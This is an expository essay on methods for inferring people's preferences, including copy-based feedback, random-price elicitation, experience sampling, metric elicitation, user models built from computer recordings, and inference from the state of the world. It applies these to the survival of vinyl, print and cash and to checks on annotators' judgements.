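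Suppose users like 60% of answers to factual questions and copy half of the ones they like. They like 80% of replies to messages about a bereavement, but copy only one in twenty of the ones they like. They therefore copy 30% of the factual answers and 4% of the bereavement replies. A model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will rate the factual answers far higher. People copy text they can use elsewhere, so this mistake favours functional writing.

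The researchers' method estimates the probability that a user liked an answer without copying it. If p is the share of answers users like and t is the share of liked answers they copy, this probability is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

That gives 43% for the uncopied factual answers and 79% for the uncopied replies about a bereavement. Finding p and t is hard because the copy rate shows only their product. A rate of 4% could also mean that users liked 8% of the replies and copied half of those. The researchers prove that their training is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but a developer can't confirm those probabilities from copies alone. Their experiments simulated the copying from existing ratings, so they don't show how well the method works with real users.

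### Prices that people really pay

A sale shows that the buyer accepted the asking price, but not how much more she would have paid. Her answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to that amount, because she can exaggerate without having to pay what she says. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by an average factor of about three when no real money was involved.

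In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak adapted the idea for a single buyer in 1964. The buyer names the most she would pay, and then a computer draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys at the drawn price, and otherwise she can't buy.

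Her best strategy is to name the highest price she would really pay. Suppose a record is worth £24 to her. If she says £18 and the computer draws £21, she misses a purchase that would have left her £3 better off. If she says £30 and it draws £27, she pays £3 more than the record is worth to her. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to language models by making each model perform the task it chose.

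People don't always see why honesty is the best strategy. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (2014) gave people a card they could exchange for $2 and used a version of this procedure to ask for their selling price. Most named a price other than $2 on their first try. A fan who would pay £40 for a record also has no reason to say so if a nearby shop sells it for £25. And bids can depend on whether people expect to pay by card or in cash, as the auction of basketball tickets showed.

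### Feelings during use

Experience sampling measures how people feel while they use a product, whereas a price reflects what they expect from it. In the 1970s the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues gave people pagers that beeped at random times, and researchers now use phones. At each signal, people note what they are doing and how they feel, without having to explain why.

Suppose Maya, the record buyer in the invented interview, rates her mood at 5.8 out of 7 when playing records and 5.0 when streaming. The records may explain the difference, but she plays them on Sunday mornings and streams music on the bus. A researcher could ask her to toss a coin each Sunday to decide whether to play a record or stream. If the gap then fell to 0.3, most of the original difference would have come from the occasion.

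Feelings during use don't fully explain later choices. Derrick Wirtz and colleagues (2003) prompted students at random times during their spring holidays to report how they felt. The students' later memories of how much they had enjoyed the trip were better than these reports at predicting whether they wanted a similar one. Random prompts also rarely catch motives that matter between uses. A full bookshelf may please its owner for a few seconds a week, and a household that keeps cash in case of a power cut gets no pleasure from it until one happens.

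### Finding an expert's weighting

Metric elicitation uses a series of comparisons to infer how much someone cares about different kinds of error. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a doctor and a program that diagnoses cancer, which can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. The doctor sees the error counts of two programs and picks one, rather than saying how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Her choices rule out some weightings of the two errors, and the next comparisons narrow the range that remains. The paper proves that this method needs close to the smallest possible number of questions and tolerates some mistakes in the answers.

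Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the procedure on ten people, half of whom said they knew nothing about healthcare. The weight could initially be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each set of four comparisons halved that range, so five sets narrowed it to a width of about 0.03. For three of the ten, detecting a cancer counted seven times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient. Across the group, this ratio ranged from just under 2 to about 31.

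The researchers then used each person's weighting to predict 15 more of that person's choices. The predictions were right more than 85% of the time for nine people and 73% for the tenth. All ten people knew that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, so the comparisons recovered something people struggled to state. Ali and colleagues had no rival method for comparison, so it's unclear how impressive the predictions are. A simple rule of always choosing the program that finds more cancers might have done nearly as well.

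Like a rubric, the method covers only the qualities that somebody has listed.

### Models built from recorded computer use

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, avoid a fixed list by recording what people do on their computers. A language model reads emails or screenshots and writes statements about the person, each with a confidence score. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. In one example, it had recorded that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sent some recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system revised the statement to describe the recipes as a regular distraction and raised its confidence score from 6 to 10 out of 10.

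Eighteen people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those to which the system had assigned the highest confidence. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days and rated 79% of its statements as accurate. These ratings may be generous, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. Mixing in statements about other participants would be a stricter test.

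The system can also give a reason that the evidence doesn't support. One participant sometimes ordered food deliveries, and the system concluded that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it. The emails would have looked much the same if the participant's oven had been broken or if friends had come round for a takeaway every Friday. The system starts by observing choices but ends by writing a plausible reason, much like the rationales in *PALMs*.

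These methods are highly intrusive. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy. Some named a participant's friends, and others came from a phishing email that the system had mistaken for the participant's own interests. The researchers ran the models on their own secure servers, but one person in the screen study still said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher. Two others sometimes forgot it was running, which probably made their behaviour more natural but also meant they weren't always aware of what they were sharing.

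*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone recordings from 20 people to predict what each would do next. An LLM judge scored how well each predicted sequence of actions matched the real one, from 0 to 1, and 17% of the predictions scored at least 0.5. That is a fair result when people could do thousands of different things. But one user used the phone mostly to fill in surveys, and predicting the next survey doesn't show whether this person enjoyed them or needed the money.

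Screen recordings also overrepresent digital products. A phone can record every e-book page someone reads and every song they stream, but not what they read in print, play on a turntable or buy with coins. A model trained on the recordings might predict that the phone's owner has no use for paperbacks, vinyl or cash.

### The unbroken vase

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. In the main example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its path. The robot has never seen Alice move around the room, but it can see that the vase is intact. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

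The algorithm starts with a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and looks for the weight Alice gives to each. It assumes that she usually, but not always, chose the actions that served her preferences best. For any set of weights, it can then calculate the probability of every possible history of her movements. Adding up the histories that end with the room as it is now gives

P(room | weights) = the sum of P(history | weights) over those histories

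The algorithm adjusts the weights to maximize this probability. The robot then acts on a combination of these weights and its instructions.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the chance that it survives all ten crossings is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1%. If she cares enough to avoid it 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The intact vase is therefore roughly 900 times as likely if she cares. After a single crossing, it would be only about twice as likely. If the vase stood in a corner she never passed, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

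The researchers tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. In one, a toy train ran round a track. A robot programmed to avoid changing anything broke the train immediately, because that kept the train in the same place. A robot using the new algorithm left the train alone, because the algorithm inferred that it moved by itself. In another room, the algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples, so the robot picked more.

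Two other rooms show the algorithm's limits. In one, Alice had used a battery to keep the train running. The algorithm inferred that she liked a running train and that she disliked having batteries, because her actions fitted both motives almost equally well. In the other, the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice had never needed to avoid the vase, so the robot walked straight through it. When the algorithm wasn't given her starting point, it considered routes that passed the vase and so learned to avoid it.

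The algorithm also needs the number of turns Alice has had in the room. If she has had 100 turns, an intact vase is stronger evidence that she cares about it, but two apples in the basket suggest that she hardly wants apples. The researchers gave the algorithm the features and an exact model of how each room worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the supplied features with learned ones. Simulated robots could reproduce some skills, such as balancing on one leg, from as little as a single snapshot, but the method still needed a simulator of their world.

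### Is the survival of print, cash and vinyl similar?

The survival of print books, cash and records is evidence of people's preferences, as the intact vase is, only if people had a real alternative. When a café has no card terminal, a customer's cash payment shows nothing about which method she prefers, just as the distant vase shows nothing about Alice's preferences. Readers have had a better chance to choose, since most new novels come out both in print and as e-books.

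The inference also depends on what would have happened if people hadn't cared, because old technologies can survive out of habit. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Habit can't explain why vinyl came back, since most people had stopped buying it and many of the new buyers are too young to have formed the habit. It may explain part of print's survival, because children still learn to read from paper books, and it probably explains more of the remaining use of cash.

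The law makes observed choices about cash much harder to interpret. A Swedish food shop that accepts cash in 2027 may do so only because a rule that took effect in July 2026 requires it. Clothes shops would give better evidence, because the rule doesn't cover them.

Sunk costs could matter for all three. Somebody who has spent £300 on a turntable may keep buying records to justify the expense, and a shop may accept cash until its safe and tills wear out. But many of the vinyl buyers in Luminate's survey had no record player, so that expense can't explain their purchases. For cash, it would help to know whether shops replace the equipment when it breaks.

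Marketing, especially of limited editions, is the strongest rival explanation for vinyl's recent growth, so sales of plain reissues would be better evidence of what people like about records. Publishers also helped print sales when they raised e-book prices.

Vinyl's return is good evidence that some people want something records offer, though the size of the market exaggerates how much they want it. The survival of print books is reasonable evidence of the same kind. The presence of cash in shops is weaker evidence, because habit, law and a lack of alternatives could explain much of it.

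Preferences inferred from what survives also depend on when someone looks. According to Shah and colleagues, the weights their algorithm infers usually favour keeping things as they are. It might have inferred in 1975 that people would always want LPs, and in 2006, when Americans were buying very few, that hardly anyone wanted them.

The things people own can be more informative than sales figures. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet that offers a route to a goal but has no footprints, which suggests that people have deliberately walked round it. Similarly, if someone with a turntable has left a record in its shrink-wrap for five years, she probably didn't buy it to play. The wrapping shows much less if she has no turntable.

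### Compulsion and unfamiliar situations

An observed choice may not reflect what someone values. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that took the mess as his preference would leave it. Compulsive behaviour is harder to interpret because the person, unlike Bob, has an alternative. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a habitual procrastinator may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. More recordings would only make the model better at predicting the habit. To find out whether users endorse a habit, a developer has to ask them, or at least give them an easy way to stop and see whether they use it.

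Even a choice that someone fully endorses can have several possible reasons. Publishers often release a hardback about a year before the paperback. A model trained on a reader's purchases may correctly predict that she will buy the hardback, whether she likes the binding or just doesn't want to wait. If a publisher releases both on the same day, those reasons lead to different choices, and her past purchases can't show which reason was hers.

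### An experiment with vinyl buyers

An experiment can separate features that always come together in shops. In this invented example, researchers recruit 800 vinyl buyers and randomly assign 100 to each of eight versions of the same album. The disc either plays normally or has no groove and is silent. The sleeve is either plain or fully illustrated, and the edition is either unlimited or numbered and limited to 500. Everyone can already stream the album free. The researchers then use the random-price procedure with real money, which gives buyers a reason to state the most they would actually pay.

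| Playable | Illustrated sleeve | Numbered edition | Average price named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | £4 |
| Yes | No | No | £10 |
| No | Yes | No | £9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | £17 |
| No | No | Yes | £5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | £11 |
| No | Yes | Yes | £14 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | £22 |

To find the value of being able to play the record, the researchers compare versions that differ only in that respect. The price differences are £6, £8, £6 and £8, an average of £7. The same calculation gives £8 for the sleeve and £3 for the numbered edition. The three values add up to £18, the difference between the cheapest version and the most expensive.

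Numbering adds an average of only £1 to the price of a record in a plain sleeve but £5 to one in an illustrated sleeve, so people seem to value scarcity mainly when the record is also worth looking at. If individual prices have a standard deviation of £10, the margin of error is about £1.40 for each average price and £2.80 for the £4 difference between the two effects. That difference is therefore probably real, but the experiment can't show whether the sleeve or the ability to play the record is worth more.

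These results would help predict sales of a product no shop has offered. The average buyer here values a silent, numbered disc in an illustrated sleeve at £14. Past sales couldn't have shown that, because every record on sale could be played.

The experiment distinguishes playing a record from looking at it or owning a rare one, but each of the three values still combines several motives. The £7 could reflect the sound, the ritual of turning the record over, or the wish to give a present that works. A machine that turned the record over automatically would remove some of the ritual but keep the sound. The £8 for the sleeve could come from enjoying it privately or from showing it to visitors. Some people may pay for a numbered copy for a functional reason, because they expect to sell it at a profit. The researchers could test this by offering some buyers a copy stamped "not for resale", though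 the stamp might also make the sleeve less attractive.

The buyer would own any of the eight versions, so the experiment can't measure the value of ownership. That would require a group who could only rent the record, as in the textbook experiment. The £4 that people would pay for a plain, silent disc might reflect ownership, support for the artist or curiosity.

An average can also combine very different buyers. If half of them have a turntable and would pay £12 more for a playable disc, while the other half would pay only £2 more, the average is still £7. The researchers can check this by asking buyers whether they own a turntable, which is a question about a fact rather than a motive.

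### A cheap check for annotators

AI developers could use a simpler experiment to test whether asking annotators for reasons changes their judgements. The annotators choose between two answers, write down their reasons, and then choose again. A control group does an unrelated task of the same length between the two choices, because some people change their minds anyway.

Suppose 200 people in each group compare two messages of condolence, and 120 in each group initially prefer the warmer one. After writing their reasons, 30 people switch away from it and 6 switch to it, so 96 now prefer it. In the control group, 14 switch away and 12 switch to it, so 118 prefer it. Asking for reasons therefore reduced the warmer message's share by about 11 percentage points.

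The check may underestimate the effect, because people like to be consistent and may stick to their first choice. The request for reasons should be a surprise, since expecting it can affect the first choice. Annotators will expect it after the first few pairs, so the developer would then need new annotators or a comparison with people who are never asked.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) suggests that an exercise meant to draw on annotators' own experience can change what they base their judgements on without making them less certain. After the exercise, 51% of rationales relied on the annotator's personal position, such as an episode from their life or membership of a group, compared with 21% in a control group. Only 13% relied solely on the literal wording, compared with 41% in the control group. The share that committed to a single reading hardly differed (71% against 64%), so annotators'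 confidence would not have revealed the change. Both groups wrote rationales, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of asking for reasons.

A developer could run the check separately for each kind of task. If asking for reasons changes judgements about condolence messages but not about code, the developer can keep requiring explanations for code and train on people's first choices for the messages.
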